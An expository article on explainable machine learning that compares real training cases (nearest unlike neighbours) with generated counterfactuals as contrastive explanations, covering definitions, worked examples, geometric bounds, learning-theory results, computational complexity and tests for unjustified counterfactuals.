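# Real training examples as contrastive explanations, compared with generated counterfactuals

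## What a contrastive training example is

Contrastive explanation is one of several methods for making the output of machine-learning systems understandable. It compares a case with a similar one that had a different outcome, so that a person can see what separates the two. Most work on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse the loan". Developers train a modern classifier on a large collection of past cases whose classes people have already recorded, instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the output fits those cases reasonably well. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and a list of them would not help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision.

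A bank that wants to explain why it refused a loan can search its past cases for a real customer who resembled the applicant but got the loan. It can also generate an artificial case by changing the applicant's details until the classifier's answer changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Researchers disagree about which kind of case is more informative, partly because they use "informative" and several other words in different senses.

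### Cases, labels and distance

A case is a list of feature values, such as income, age and the sum requested. The training set is the set of cases the classifier learned from. Each training case has a recorded label, which is the class the dataset gives it. Many authors call this the ground-truth label, but that name overstates its reliability, since recorded labels can be wrong. The predicted label is the class the trained classifier assigns to a case. It can differ from the recorded label even on the training set, because training rarely reproduces every recorded label. The query is the case whose prediction someone wants explained.

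Each possible case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes.

Whether two cases are close depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, and Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. Both depend on the units. With time in hours and weight in kilograms, a difference of one hour counts as much as a difference of one kilogram. With time in minutes, the same hour counts as much as 60 kilograms, so the nearest case can change even though the cases themselves are the same. For images, raw pixel differences mean little, so researchers often measure distance in an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents an input at one of a network's layers.

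With a training set $D$ of cases $x_i$ and recorded labels $y_i$, a classifier $h$, a distance $d$ and a query $x$, the nearest unlike neighbour of the query is

$$\mathrm{NUN}(x)=\underset{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D,\;\; y_i\neq h(x)}{\arg\min}\; d(x,x_i)$$

The nearest unlike neighbour is the training case closest to the query among those whose recorded label differs from the query's predicted label. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use this definition with Euclidean distance in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, reasoning that the result is always a realistic instance. "Contrastive training example" is the broader term for any real training case that is close to the query and has a recorded label different from the query's predicted label. Some authors call such cases native or endogenous counterfactuals. The nearest like neighbour is the closest training case whose recorded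 label matches the query's predicted label.

With more than two classes, someone also has to decide whether the contrasting example can come from any other class or must come from a particular one. In *How close is too close?*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2022) used a dataset that sorts patients into high, medium and low risk of lung cancer, and wanted explanations that lead to low risk. A high-risk patient's nearest unlike neighbour might well be a medium-risk patient, who provides a contrast but not an example of low risk.

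### The blood-alcohol example

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine a phone app that predicts whether someone who has been drinking is over the legal limit for driving. The query is an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts "over". The case base, which is the stored collection of cases, holds two candidates labelled "under".

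| Feature | Query | Good contrasting case | Poor contrasting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Meal | Empty stomach | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
| Units drunk | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Level | Over | Under | Under |

The good case differs from the query only in drinking time. The poor case differs in four features, which have opposing effects. More time and a full stomach lower the alcohol level, but half a unit more raises it, and a woman usually reaches a higher level than a man of the same weight from the same drink. A reader of the poor case knows that some combination of these changes goes with a reading under the limit, but cannot tell which of them were responsible.

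Researchers call a contrasting case sparse if it differs from the query in few features. Keane and Smyth count a case as good if it differs in no more than two. They base this on experiments in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differ in a single feature, though they concede that nobody had specifically tested this preference on explanations of AI systems. Measured quantities also need a tolerance, or 80.0 kg and 80.3 kg would count as different. Most datasets contain few real cases sparse enough to count as good.

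Two other common standards are proximity and plausibility. Proximity is how close the explaining case is to the query. It differs from sparsity because a case can be close to the query while differing slightly in every feature, or far from it while differing in only one. Plausibility is how well a case fits the distribution of the real data. Keane and Smyth argue that real cases are inherently plausible because they are experiences from the domain. That is mostly right, but a dataset can also contain typing errors and freak cases. A plausible case may also be unattainable. The woman in the last column is a plausible drinker, but the man cannot get under the limit by taking on all her characteristics.

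His nearest like neighbour would have been a man of similar build and habits who was over the limit when the police tested his breath. That example supports the prediction but doesn't show what would have to be different for the prediction to change.

### Generated and hybrid counterfactuals

A generated counterfactual is an artificial case, computed by changing the query until the predicted label changes. Wachter and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem which much later work has taken over. Suppose the classifier, with weights $w$, gives each case a numerical score $f_w(x)$, and $y'$ is the score one would like to see. The counterfactual $x'$ is then the solution of

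$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures the gap between the altered case's score and the wanted score, and the other term measures the distance from the query. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term. When $\lambda$ is small, the best solution stays near the query and misses the wanted score, and raising $\lambda$ penalizes that miss more heavily. Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and repeat until the score is close enough. The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the case while holding the model's weights fixed. Because it can get stuck in a poor solution, they start it several times from random values and keep the best result, or keep several results and offer the person a choice of explanations.

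For the distance they recommend a scaled Manhattan distance,

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$: the median, over the dataset, of how far each value lies from the feature's own median. Suppose five people in the blood-alcohol data drank for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours. The median is 3 hours, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7 hours, and the median of those is 1 hour. The standard deviation of the same five numbers is about 3.2 hours, because the one long evening dominates it. Dividing by the median absolute deviation makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot anyway, and lets outliers distort the scale less. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions in which most features stay exactly as they were, so the distance favours sparsity as well as proximity. (It needs a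 supplement for a two-valued feature such as gender. As soon as more than half the cases share one value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the division fails.)

On this scale, the good case in the blood-alcohol example is 0.5 from the query. If the classifier's label changes at one hour and twelve minutes, a generated counterfactual can be just past that point, about 0.2 from the query, even though nobody in the data drank for exactly that long. Wijekoon and colleagues note more generally that the nearest unlike neighbour may be a valid counterfactual, but an artificial case can be closer to the query.

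The search can return implausible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance-exam score and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then computed what would have to change for each student to receive an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned implausible grade-point averages instead, including −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation removed most of these implausible values. The student who had needed a grade-point average of 8.4 now needed to raise it from 2.7 to 2.9 and the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1.

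These failures are easy to spot in a table with three columns but harder to spot in images. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is essentially the one other researchers use to construct adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people can barely see but that switch the predicted label. They suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they did not consider counterfactuals reliable explanations for images without further research. One proposed safeguard is to require justified counterfactuals, which can be connected to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. This excludes counterfactuals in isolated regions that are artifacts of the classifier.

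A hybrid counterfactual falls between the real and the generated case. It is an artificial case that mixes feature values of the query with those of a real training case. DisCERN, the algorithm of Wijekoon and colleagues, first finds the nearest unlike neighbour. It then ranks the query's features by how much each contributed to the prediction and copies the neighbour's values into the query one at a time, in that order, until the classifier's answer changes. In the poor case from the table, if drinking time ranks first, the algorithm tries an 80 kg man with an empty stomach and six units over three hours. If the classifier puts him under the limit, he is the explanation. Each of his values comes from a real person, though there may be no real person with that combination. Keane and Smyth also mix values, but they start from pairs of real cases that already make good contrasts. They find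 the pair most similar to the query, identify the one or two features that differ between its members, and change only those features in the query.

Individual training cases do not appear in Wachter's loss, which is used to generate counterfactuals. The data affect it only through the trained weights and the scaling of the distance. The formula for the nearest unlike neighbour, with distance measured on the raw features, uses the classifier only to predict the query's label. Xplique's *Naive CounterFactuals*, the documentation page of a software library that retrieves such neighbours, tells users to measure distance in a space derived from the model, because otherwise the model plays no part in the search and the result does not explain the model.

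### Where the idea comes from

Teaching by close contrast is older than any of these methods. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from examples and from what Winston called near misses, cases that fall outside the concept because of a small difference. Two upright blocks with a third across the top form an arch. If the uprights touch, the structure is a near miss, from which the program could infer that the gap matters. A teacher who already knew the concept had to supply every near miss as a hand-coded description.

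Finding the nearest unlike neighbour requires no supervision beyond the recorded labels. The name comes from Belur Dasarathy, an engineer who worked on nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. This method is simple but slow when there are many stored cases. Dasarathy (1991), in *A computational demand optimization aide for nearest-neighbor-based decision systems*, proposed a way to store fewer cases without losing accuracy on the original ones. Xplique dates the nearest unlike neighbour to this paper's year, 1991, but the paper's abstract does not contain the term. The safer date is 1994, when Dasarathy (1994) described the same method in almost the same words in *Minimal consistent set (MCS) identification for optimal nearest neighbor decision systems design*. Zhang and Sun (2002), in *Optimal reference subset selection for nearest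 neighbor classification by tabu search*, trace the definition to that 1994 paper.

For each stored case, the thinning procedure finds the nearest case with a different label. If the thinned store keeps at least one case of the same class that is closer than this unlike neighbour, the stored case will be classified correctly, because its nearest neighbour cannot belong to another class. On the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, the procedure kept 15 cases. Dasarathy conjectured that the result was always the smallest possible set, but others found sets of 12 and then 11. The unlike neighbour here marks a class boundary for the machine, and users don't see it.

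Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, brought the nearest unlike neighbour closer to explanation by using it to measure confidence in a decision. A user could compare that confidence with a threshold before accepting the decision. By 2010 the concept was common in the study of nearest-neighbour methods, and Marchiori (2010) calls it a popular relation. Its use for explanation came last. Systems in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar old ones, had long justified their answers with nearest like neighbours. Keane and Smyth found few papers in that field that seriously considered unlike neighbours for explanation. The exceptions, by Cunningham, Nugent and colleagues, used them mainly to indicate how confident a user should be near a decision boundary.

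### Unlike by which label?

This history helps explain why the current literature is unclear about which label makes a neighbour "unlike". In Dasarathy's setting the stored cases are the classifier. When a stored case is the query, its nearest neighbour is itself, so its predicted label equals its recorded label (unless the store holds duplicates with conflicting labels), and researchers did not have to say which label they meant. The distinction matters once researchers pair the case base with a separate, opaque classifier and look up cases to explain that classifier's predictions, an arrangement that Keane and Smyth call a twin system. A training case then has two labels that can disagree, and a neighbour can be unlike the query by its recorded label, its predicted label, or both.

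Authors do not always say whether they mean recorded or predicted labels. Zhu and colleagues compare the neighbour's recorded label with the query's predicted label. Wijekoon and colleagues use a very similar formula, but in their experiments the trained classifier fills the case base with labelled training data, which suggests that both labels are predicted. Xplique defines the nearest unlike neighbour by its label, but later on the same page describes a search for the closest case with a different prediction.

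The choice makes no difference where the classifier is right about everything. Where it is wrong about the neighbour, it matters a good deal. Take the driver again, with the predicted label "over", and consider what one nearby training case can look like:

| Recorded label of neighbour | Predicted label of neighbour | Unlike the query by |
|---|---|---|
| Under | Under | Both labels |
| Under | Over | Recorded label only |
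| Over | Under | Predicted label only |
| Over | Over | Neither |

A neighbour labelled as under the limit but classified as over it is evidence that someone much like the driver was fit to drive and that the classifier is wrong about that person, although the label could be wrong instead. This neighbour can't show the driver how to change the prediction, because the classifier would still predict "over" if he matched it in every feature. DisCERN would also fail with this neighbour, because it relies on the prediction having changed by the time the last feature is copied across.

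The opposite mismatch is more dangerous to act on. If the neighbour was over the limit but the classifier puts it under, it shows correctly what the app would answer but is misleading about the law. The driver could wait until his details matched the neighbour's, be told by the app that he was under the limit, and fail a breath test. Requiring both labels to differ removes both problems, but the neighbour may then be farther away, because the nearest case that meets both conditions can never be closer than the nearest case required to meet just one.

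Suppose the classifier predicts that the driver is over the limit when he is really under it. An unlike neighbour by recorded label is then a similar person with the label he should have received, which gives him a reason to question the prediction. But he might see the same neighbour if the prediction were correct and he were close to the boundary. An unlike neighbour by predicted label shows him how far he is from a case that the app classifies as under the limit, but gives no hint that his own prediction is wrong.

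Some definitions compare the neighbour's label with the query's own recorded label, as Dasarathy's could. In a two-class problem, this fails for misclassified queries, because the search returns a case labelled "over", the same label that the classifier predicted, and so provides no contrast. A new query also has no recorded label to compare. When researchers take their queries from the training set, the formula given earlier returns any misclassified case as its own nearest contrast, at distance zero, so they have to exclude that case from the search.

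Some researchers instead look for the training cases whose removal would change the prediction on the query once the classifier is retrained. These cases influenced what the classifier learned, but they need not be contrastive examples, because many of them may have the same label as the prediction.

### Four senses of "informative"

Keane and Smyth defend the good case in the blood-alcohol example by saying that it tells the driver more about the causal dependencies in the domain, that it gives him something to act on, and that counterfactuals can reveal which feature differences affect the decision boundary. These are separate claims, and a case can satisfy one but not the others.

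A real example can be informative about the data. That a man drank six units over an hour and a half and was under the limit is a fact about drinkers, however a classifier labels him. A single pair does not establish that the extra half hour was the cause, because the two men may differ in ways that nobody recorded. But the man is still an observation in the dataset, whereas a generated case adds no observation to it.

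An example can also be informative about the model, meaning that a person learns from it how the classifier's output depends on its input. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals are meant to inform people about the model, not the world. In their terms, such statements describe a subject's beliefs, which need not reflect reality. Suppose, to adapt their example, that Ann trusts Bob because he is a Capricorn. It is true and useful to know that Ann would stop trusting Bob if she learned that his birthday fell under another sign, but this is not evidence about Capricorns.

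The third sense concerns what to change to get a different decision in future. This is the last of the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations, after understanding a decision and contesting it. What to change depends on the classifier, because the altered case has to receive the wanted label, and on the person, who can wait half an hour but cannot change sex or grow younger. A counterfactual may therefore describe the model accurately but be of no practical use.

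Finally, an example can be informative for a person's judgement if seeing it helps them predict the classifier's behaviour, notice its mistakes, or make better decisions with its help. This can't be determined from the example's properties alone. Keane and Smyth used the distance between query and counterfactual as a proxy for usefulness, assuming that closer cases explain better, but acknowledged that a real test would need a series of user trials.

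## What theory says each kind of example can tell about a classifier

Part of what we can learn about a model from an example follows from geometry alone, and a one-feature classifier is enough to show most of it.

### A loan decision with one feature

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and its classifier approves everyone at or above a threshold. In the training set, the highest score among refused applicants is 0.55 and the lowest among approved applicants is 0.61. Training happened to put the threshold at 0.58. A new applicant scores 0.50, so the classifier refuses the loan.

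This applicant's nearest unlike neighbour is the approved customer at 0.61, who is 0.11 away. An exact search for a generated counterfactual returns the model's threshold, 0.58, which is 0.08 away. The real customer does not determine the threshold, because any threshold above 0.55 and no higher than 0.61 would classify the training cases correctly and give the same nearest unlike neighbour. If the bank retrained the classifier and the threshold moved to 0.56, the generated counterfactual would also move to 0.56, but the nearest unlike neighbour would still be the customer at 0.61.

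Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves learns more from a generated counterfactual than from a real example. This is the strongest theoretical objection to calling real examples more informative without qualification.

The real cases are informative about the data instead. The approved customer at 0.61 has a nearest unlike neighbour too, the refused customer at 0.55, and the bank has no experience of anyone between those two. The data leave the threshold open within that gap. The figure of 0.58 comes from the training procedure, and a generated counterfactual presented on its own gives no hint of this. (It takes both real cases to see the gap, since the customer at 0.61 marks only its upper edge.)

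The gap also affects which score the applicant should aim for. Suppose she raises her score to 0.58, but the bank meanwhile retrains the classifier on the same data and gets a threshold of 0.60. The bank will refuse her again. The real example's score of 0.61 is 0.03 higher but is a safer target, because it passes under every threshold that fits the recorded cases.

### How far away the boundary can be

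The same reasoning works with any number of features. Suppose the classifier gives the query $x$ and some other case $z$ different labels. On a straight line from $x$ to $z$, the predicted label has to change at least once, and the point where it changes lies on the decision boundary. That point is no farther from $x$ than $z$ is. With $r(x)$ for the distance from the query to the boundary,

$$h(z)\neq h(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x)\le d(x,z)$$

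This holds for Euclidean and Manhattan distance, for any classifier on numerical features, and whether $z$ is real or artificial. The distance to a nearest unlike neighbour is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and the distance to the closest possible counterfactual is the exact distance to the boundary. Most software searches inexactly, so the counterfactual it finds gives only another upper limit.

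The bound does not limit how near the boundary can be. The label may change more than once along the line, which can leave the query's region, re-enter it and leave again. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket also satisfies the bound, so a short distance does not make a counterfactual justified.

The bound fails if only the recorded label differs. Suppose the loan data also included a customer with a score of 0.57 whom the bank approved, although the classifier would refuse anyone with that score. This customer would be the nearest unlike neighbour by recorded label, 0.07 from the query, but the boundary is 0.08 away. The error is small here, but it has no upper limit. If a classifier refuses everybody, it has no boundary, yet each applicant still has a nearest unlike neighbour by recorded label. The distance can therefore be read as a fact about the model only after running the classifier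 on the neighbour to check that its prediction differs, which takes one extra prediction.

### When the training cases are the classifier

For an opaque classifier, no finite set of real cases can guarantee a minimum distance from an input to the decision boundary, because the label might change anywhere between the cases. The exception is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, as in Dasarathy's work, which gives each input the label of its closest training case.

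Let $a$ be the distance from the query to its nearest like neighbour and $b$ the distance to its nearest unlike neighbour, with $a<b$. Now change the query by an amount $\delta$. The like neighbour is then at most $a+\delta$ away, and every unlike case is still at least $b-\delta$ away. The prediction stays the same as long as

$$a+\delta<b-\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta<\frac{b-a}{2}$$

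With $a=1$ and $b=3$, no change smaller than 1 can alter the prediction, and by the earlier bound, some change of at most 3 will. The pair of real neighbours gives information about this model that a single contrasting case does not. Researchers also use the ratio of the two distances to judge how far to trust other classifiers' predictions, but the guarantee does not apply to those classifiers.

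Where the boundary lies between 1 and 3 depends on the directions of the neighbours. If the two neighbours lie on opposite sides of the query, the point midway between them is exactly 1 away. If they lie in the same direction, it is 2 away. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, give a sharper guarantee for Euclidean distance that takes this into account. For one like and one unlike case that are a distance $c$ apart, it is

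$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2c}$$

which gives 1 for $c=4$ and 2 for $c=2$. Since $c$ can never exceed $a+b$, the result is never below $(b-a)/2$. With more training cases, one computes this value for each unlike case, using whichever like case gives the largest value, and then takes the smallest of the results.

The shortest path to the boundary need not lead straight towards an unlike training case. Wang and colleagues found the opposite claim in earlier work and showed that the distance it gives can be too large by any factor. For example, if the query is at the origin of a plane, with a like case at (10, −1) and an unlike case at (10, 1.1), the boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.05. The shortest path is therefore 0.05 straight up, while the straight path towards the unlike case meets the boundary after 0.46, about nine times as far. The unlike case is 10.06 away, so its distance is useless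 as an estimate of the distance to the boundary, even though nothing about the case is wrong or unusual.

To find the exact minimum, they take each unlike case in turn, compute the smallest change that brings the query at least as close to it as to every like case, and then choose the smallest of these changes. Each step is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Their program finished the whole series in about 3 seconds because it discarded most of the problems without solving them, while a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for a single problem with 6,000 cases.

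Developers can also train for a wide margin of this sort. The method in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) adjusts the distance measure to enlarge the "certified neighbourhood", the largest ball within which a training case can move without changing the label of its nearest neighbour.

### Why the nearest unlike neighbour may be far away

The gap in the loan example is narrow because the data have only one dimension. Suppose $n$ training cases of the other class spread evenly over a region with $d$ dimensions. The number of them within a distance $r$ of a given point in the region grows in proportion to $n\,r^d$. The nearest one lies roughly where that number reaches one, so its distance shrinks as

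$$r\propto n^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is twice as much in one dimension, four times as much in two, and 1,024 times as much in ten. A million cases spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube are still about a quarter of the cube's side apart.

The relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It can be far lower than the number of features, because features often vary together. However, $n$ counts only the cases of the other class. If one training case in a hundred is an approval, the nearest approval in ten dimensions is about 1.6 times as far away as it would be if every case were an approval.

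The formula describes a query at the edge of the other class. For a query deep inside its own class, the distance also has a minimum that more data cannot reduce, because the unlike neighbour cannot be closer than the nearest place where the other class occurs. A large distance can therefore mean either that the classes are well separated or that the data are sparse, and a reader cannot determine which from the distance alone.

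Generated counterfactuals do not depend on the spacing of the data in this way, because the search can stop at any point in the space. But if training cases are far apart, the boundary could have been in many other places between them. The search then finds exactly where the model's boundary lies, even though the data hardly constrain its position.

### What a closest counterfactual says about direction

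Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that, with Euclidean distance and a smooth boundary, the line from a query to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest counterfactual therefore gives the boundary's orientation at that point as well as its distance from the query. The right angle follows because a ball inflated around the query first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. The ball and the boundary share a tangent plane there, and the ball's radius is perpendicular to that plane.

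Suppose an applicant's closest counterfactual has 3 more units of income and 1 more unit of job tenure, measured on comparable scales. Near that counterfactual, the classifier gives income three times the weight of tenure. We couldn't conclude this from a real approved customer who differs from the applicant by the same amounts, because those differences depend on who happened to apply.

Enough of these tangent planes can reproduce the model. If the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved points stays inside it, the planes enclose it more tightly as their number grows. Dissanayake and Dutta show that, for a large number $n$ of random counterfactual queries, the copy is expected to disagree with the original on a share of cases that shrinks on the order of $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With ten features, halving the disagreement takes about 23 times as many counterfactuals.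 This figure isn't directly comparable with the factor of 1,024, which concerns a distance, and few real classifiers have convex regions. Still, the result shows how much exact counterfactuals disclose about a model to someone who knows how the system computes them.

Without that knowledge, someone training a copy might treat the counterfactuals as ordinary labelled cases. The copy's boundary would then end up in the wrong place, because training tends to leave a margin on both sides. In the loan example, the copy would be trained on a refusal at 0.50 and an approval at 0.58, and might put the threshold halfway between them, at 0.54, when the correct threshold is 0.58. Dissanayake and Dutta correct for this with a training loss that treats counterfactuals as points near the boundary. On four real datasets, their copies agreed with the original more often than those made with the older method.

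### Learning a rule from contrasting pairs

Learning theorists have studied the value of this knowledge more generally by asking how many labelled cases a learning algorithm, or learner, needs to identify an unknown rule from a known family. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the learner picks a case, and a source of answers called an oracle returns its correct label and a second case with the opposite label. In the minimum-distance version, the second case is the closest one to the learner's case that has the opposite label. In the proximity version, the learner also names a radius, and the oracle may return any case with the opposite label within it, or report that there is none.

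Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within an error of $\varepsilon$. With labels alone, the best strategy is to keep halving the interval, which takes about 10 queries for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Under the minimum-distance version, one query is enough because the contrasting case is the threshold.

| What comes with each label | Queries needed, up to a constant factor |
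|---|---|
| Nothing | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Any unlike case within a chosen radius | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| An approximately nearest unlike case | $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| The exactly nearest unlike case | 1 |

The third row comes from *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They consider the exact version unrealistic in many settings and so powerful that it can make learning trivial. They let the contrasting case miss the ideal point by an amount that depends on the query's distance from the boundary and is small when the query is close. If a query at distance $r$ gets a contrasting case within $r^2$ of the ideal point, a learner that starts at a distance of 0.5 and always queries the last contrasting case gets to within 0.25, then 0.0625, 0.0039 and 0.000015.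 Halving the distance four times would give about 0.03.

Contrastive examples help with some families of rules and not with others. Suppose a bank runs 20 yes-or-no checks and approves an applicant if and only if they pass every check in a secret subset. The distance between two applicants is the number of checks on which they differ (the Hamming distance). If the learner asks about an applicant who fails every check, the nearest approved applicant passes the required checks and no others, so one query reveals the whole rule. With labels alone, the learner would need 20 queries. Now suppose the bank instead approves anyone who passes an odd number of checks from a secret subset. Changing any one check in the subset flips the decision, and the oracle can change the same one every time. The contrastive examples then show only that this check matters, and the learner needs at least 19 queries.

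Mansouri and colleagues prove a limit on how much contrasting examples can help, which holds for any distance measure if the number of possible cases is finite. The limit is based on an older notion, the self-directed learner, which goes through all the cases in an order it chooses, predicts each label and then receives the true one. If the best such learner makes $M$ mistakes on the hardest rule in the family, a learner with contrasting examples needs at least $M/2$ queries.

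For the proof, suppose that some contrastive learner manages with $q$ queries, and use it to build a self-directed one:

1. When the contrastive learner asks about a case, predict any label for it. This causes at most one mistake and reveals the true label.
2. Go through the other cases from nearest to farthest, predicting that same label each time. The first mistake occurs at the nearest case with the opposite label, which is the contrasting example that the learner needs.
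3. Pass both cases on and wait for the next query.

The self-directed learner makes at most two mistakes for each query. After $q$ queries it knows the rule and makes no more mistakes, so $M$ is at most $2q$.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who passes all the checks on at least one of $s$ lists. For such rules $M$ equals $s$, so a learner needs at least $s/2$ queries with any choice of distance. An unsuitable distance can require many more. For rules written as a chain of "if this, then approve; otherwise, if that, then refuse" over 12 yes-or-no features, a learner using Hamming distance needs at least 1,023 queries, although only 4,096 different cases exist.

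The second step of the proof also shows why it helps to know how an example was chosen. Two labelled cases, a refusal at 0.50 and an approval at 0.58, place the threshold somewhere between them. If the learner also knows that 0.58 is the nearest approval, it can label every closer case as a refusal, and only one threshold is left. Similarly, a person who is told that a real example is the most similar approved customer, rather than just an approved customer, also learns that the bank approved nobody in its records who resembled the applicant more closely. Mansouri and colleagues concede that assuming perfect knowledge of the selection rule is often unrealistic in practice. They also show that without limits on the rule, the oracle could use its examples to encode the answer.

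With numerical features, these results mostly support generated counterfactuals rather than real training examples. The oracle searches the whole space of possible cases, so its exact answers lie on the boundary, where a perfect counterfactual search would also end. A training set cannot supply such answers, and it does not meet the condition in the 2026 paper because its error does not vanish as the query approaches the boundary. In the loan data, a learner that starts at 0.50 and follows the nearest unlike neighbours moves to 0.61, then alternates between 0.55 and 0.61.

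### The cost of finding each kind

Finding the nearest unlike neighbour takes one pass through the training set under any of these distance measures, but finding the closest counterfactual can be much harder, even for a classifier that consists only of its training cases. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, study classifiers that take a majority vote among the $k$ nearest training cases. They examine closest counterfactuals and sufficient reasons (sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the values of the other features).

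| Task, for a fixed odd $k$ | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a counterfactual within a given distance | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason, $k=1$ | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Check a sufficient reason, $k\geq 3$ | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard in this sense under all three distances.

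Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two cases form a plane. The region with a given label is therefore made up of flat-sided pieces, and an algorithm can efficiently find the nearest point in each. But the running time rises steeply with $k$, and Barceló and colleagues give evidence that this is unavoidable for counterfactuals.

With Manhattan distance, the problem is already hard for $k=1$ and a training set of two cases, one of each class. The proof uses instances in which changing a feature doesn't help change the classification until the feature's value reaches the interval between the two cases. Each feature then requires a certain amount of change and gives a certain benefit, so choosing which ones to change amounts to the knapsack problem, a classic hard problem. This is a difficulty for the scaled Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend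 only if the classifier also uses that distance to find its neighbours. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, and Manhattan distance measures only the size of the change, the method of Wang and colleagues still works efficiently for $k=1$.

This kind of hardness applies to the worst case. Barceló and colleagues used standard solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features. They think this is worth doing because people shown a neighbour with hundreds of features have to guess which ones matter. In one of their examples, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels a handwritten digit as a 4. The closest counterfactual changes 13 of the image's 784 pixels, and the classifier labels the result a 9 because its nearest training case is now a real 9. Readers can see which pixels the decision depended on from the counterfactual, and which training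 case was responsible for the new label from the real 9.

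## Controlled tests of whether generated counterfactuals rest on training data

Unlike a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, most classifiers don't let anyone trace a generated counterfactual back to a single training case. They also must label inputs unlike any in their training data, and a counterfactual search can end at one of these. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested how often this risk arises. They argue, for example, that a diagnostic program's explanation is useless to a physician, and may be dangerous, if no medical case supports it.

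### A test for unsupported regions

The idea of a justified counterfactual comes from this paper. A program cannot check every point on the path that joins a counterfactual to a correctly classified training case, so Laugel and colleagues accept a chain of sampled points with short gaps instead. For each query, the test has five steps:

1. Find the nearest training case that the classifier correctly assigns to another class, and draw a ball around the query that just reaches it.
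2. Pick many random points spread evenly over the ball, run the classifier on them, and keep those that it assigns to the same class as the real case.
3. Sort the kept points and the real case into clusters. Two points share a cluster if a chain of short steps between kept points joins them.
4. Count the points in the real case's cluster as justified.
5. For each remaining cluster, extend the search outwards to the next-nearest correctly classified case of that class, and add random points from the extra space. If the cluster now joins up with a real case, count its points as justified too. Otherwise repeat until the cluster stops growing or the training cases run out, and then count its points as unjustified.

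The real case in the first step is a nearest unlike neighbour by both labels. It is itself a justified counterfactual, and the closest generated counterfactual cannot be farther away, so it is reasonable to search within the ball.

An unjustified region can exist in a very accurate classifier. Laugel and colleagues trained a deliberately simple random forest, in which three decision trees vote on the class, on artificial data in the shape of two half-moons. The forest classified 98% of the held-out cases correctly. Near one query, the test found a small square that the forest assigned to the other class, even though the square contained no training cases of that class.

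The main experiments used forests of 200 trees on four datasets. Those on the Boston housing data also used a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. A second experiment ran three existing generators only on queries for which more than 25% of the kept points were unjustified, and tested whether each counterfactual they produced was justified.

| Data and classifier | Queries with an unjustified region nearby | Average unjustified share of kept points | Justified results at high-risk queries |
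|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
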